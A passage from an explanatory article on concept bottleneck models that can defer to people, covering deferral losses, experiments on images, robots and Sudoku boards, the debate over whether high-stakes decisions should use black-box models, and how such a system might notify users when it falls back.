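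Training can't minimise this count directly, so it uses a smooth loss. The loss rewards the model for answering correctly, for asking on training examples where the recorded human answer was right, and for not asking where that answer was wrong. Pugnana and colleagues prove that minimising this loss also minimises the count, provided the detectors and the label predictor learn separately and share no parameters.

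They tested the method on 10,000 everyday images in ten classes, using 16 concepts that can't distinguish deer from cats. People had labeled the images by class, and the researchers assumed that human answers about the concepts would be perfect. With no penalty for asking for help (λ = 0), accuracy was 90.7% when the model could ask only about concepts, 91.9% when it could ask only about labels and 98.4% when it could ask about both, though it still decided about 82% of the labels itself in that last case. Correct concept values were not enough, as one would expect with an incomplete vocabulary.

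A black box that could defer to a person on labels reached 94.7%, but it could not use the perfect concept answers. At λ = 0.5, where deferring is rarely worthwhile, the deferring CBM fell to 82.9% and the black box to 87.8%.

Asking a person about concepts works best when the doubt is about what the image shows. For one photograph of a sparrow, a person answered questions about five of the model's 112 concepts, including the underparts, which grass partly covered. The answers corrected the predicted species. But the label predictor uses only the concept values to determine whether a question is needed, so it could not single out the ten reptiles in group A.

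The person's average accuracy can also be misleading. In the robot experiment of *Measuring What Matters*, a simulated expert and a language model each answered about 80% of the concept questions correctly. The expert's answers gave the CBM 42% of the improvement that perfect answers would have given, and the language model's answers gave only 11%. The language model's answers about knees, the concept that most often needed correction, were guesses. Swapping the two sets of answers about knees reversed the results. A developer therefore needs p_h for the questions the person will have to answer.

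The best choice of model can also depend on whether a person will be available to correct its concepts. When 87.5% of the robots belonged to one type, ProbCBM reached 87.5% accuracy by always predicting that type, and correcting one concept per robot did not change its accuracy. The standard CBM was only 83.9% accurate without help, but reached 95.2% with at most one correction per robot.

### The Sudoku experiment

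*Measuring What Matters* also uses its Sudoku task, which has 27 concepts, to measure how much checking a model can take over from people. The researchers generated 1,000 boards with handwritten digits, half of them valid, and set each model's abstention threshold to reach a selective accuracy of 99%.

On sharp images, with 50 pixels per cell, the CBM handled 79.8% of the boards alone and the black box 2.6%. With 10 pixels per cell, the CBM handled 58.8% and the black box 4.3%. The researchers suggest that the black box did worse because it had to learn the whole rule at once, while the CBM learned to check each row, column and block separately. The black box also had fewer than 1,000 boards to learn from, so more data might narrow the gap.

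When a model abstained, a simulated person verified some of its concepts, and the model tried again. Work saved is coverage minus the average share of concepts the person verified per board. The table gives the results for sharp images, in percent.

| Model | Boards handled alone | Work saved, up to 3 concepts verified | Work saved, all verified if needed | Deferred boards still deferred with all concepts correct |
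|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBM | 79.8 | 81.9 | 74.5 | 41.6 |
| CEM | 72.5 | 80.5 | 86.1 | 11.6 |
| ProbCBM | 79.5 | 80.3 | 80.5 | 48.6 |
| ECBM | 53.1 | 67.1 | 58.0 | 38.2 |

For three of the four designs, 38% to 49% of the deferred boards stayed deferred even after every concept was verified. The vocabulary is complete, so the problem is in the label predictors. A board with two broken constraints is invalid, but the CBM's label predictor gave such boards an 89% probability of being valid. A developer who knows the rule could program it directly, and every fully verified board would then have a definite answer.

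That remedy wouldn't work for group C, where the concepts don't determine the label. Verifying both concepts for all 200 animals would reduce the work saved from 80% to 60% without settling any of the labels. If a concept is missing, the model should ask the person for the label.

More checking doesn't always save more work, even with a complete vocabulary. The CBM saved the most work with a limit of three checks per deferred board on sharp images and eight on blurred ones. Developers can choose these limits using validation data. Limits chosen this way came within one point of the work saved by the best limits for the test boards.

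### Should high-stakes decisions use a black box at all?

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that developers should stop explaining black boxes in high-stakes decisions and use interpretable models instead. Her paper called the trade-off between accuracy and transparency a myth, as Ferry and colleagues note. On this view, a person whose treatment or liberty depends on an answer should be able to check the reasons for it. A separate explanation only approximates what the black box computes, so it isn't a substitute. Wang and Lin add that different explanation methods can give different reasons for the same prediction.

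Rudin also argues that an accuracy gap often reflects a lack of effort. Some of the evidence supports her. On the animal photographs, increasing the number of concepts from nine to 85 closed almost all of the gap between the CBM and the black box. On the employment data, four rules could replace the black box for almost three quarters of the people. A developer who adds a fallback too early may never look for the missing concept.

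The opposing argument is that effort has limits, because annotation is expensive and some useful properties have no name. Wang and Lin observe that interpretable models more often perform worse than black boxes on complicated tasks. Using a readable model that misses more tumours would harm patients. Espinosa Zarlenga cites the user studies mentioned earlier to argue that users won't accept such a loss in performance, but *Measuring What Matters* cites evidence that clinicians hesitate to use accurate melanoma detectors whose predictions they can't check. Both can be true, since a doctor may reject a model for being either opaque or inaccurate.

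In the loss comparison, Rudin's position amounts to setting k high and claiming that more work can raise p_c. The claim is most convincing for tables with meaningful columns, or when a developer knows which concept is missing and can afford to annotate it. It is weaker for images whose useful properties nobody has identified. But even a very high k doesn't justify answering from concepts that are right 55% of the time. Where opaque answers are unacceptable, group C should go to a person if that person is more accurate.

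That condition can fail, because black boxes outperform experts on some tasks. Ferry and colleagues suggest that a committee of experts could verify the black box's answers, which becomes more practical as the rules handle more of the cases. The experts would still have to check those answers without seeing the reasons for them.

### What to tell the user

A model that has fallen back should at least make clear that its concepts don't explain the answer. Otherwise a user who sees "short legs, short tail, mammal" may assume that the legs and tail led to the answer "mammal". With Debot and Marra's bottleneck mode, the system could also show the answer it would give without the side channel and mark the cases where the two answers differ.

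For a hedgehog, a useful notice might read: "Short legs and a short tail don't settle whether this is a reptile or a mammal (55% reptile). The answer 'mammal' comes from an image model, without an explanation." The notice could also say how often the fallback was right on earlier inputs of the same kind, which is 91% if 82 of the 90 group C animals that the fallback labels as mammals are mammals. It should also warn the user if correcting the concepts can't change the answer. Any request for help should specify whether the person needs to supply a concept value or the label.

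The deferral and Sudoku experiments don't test notices like this one, because they use recorded or simulated human answers. A user study could test the notice by showing people the same answers with and without it. The study would measure whether people catch more of the fallback's mistakes with the notice, without rejecting more of its correct answers.
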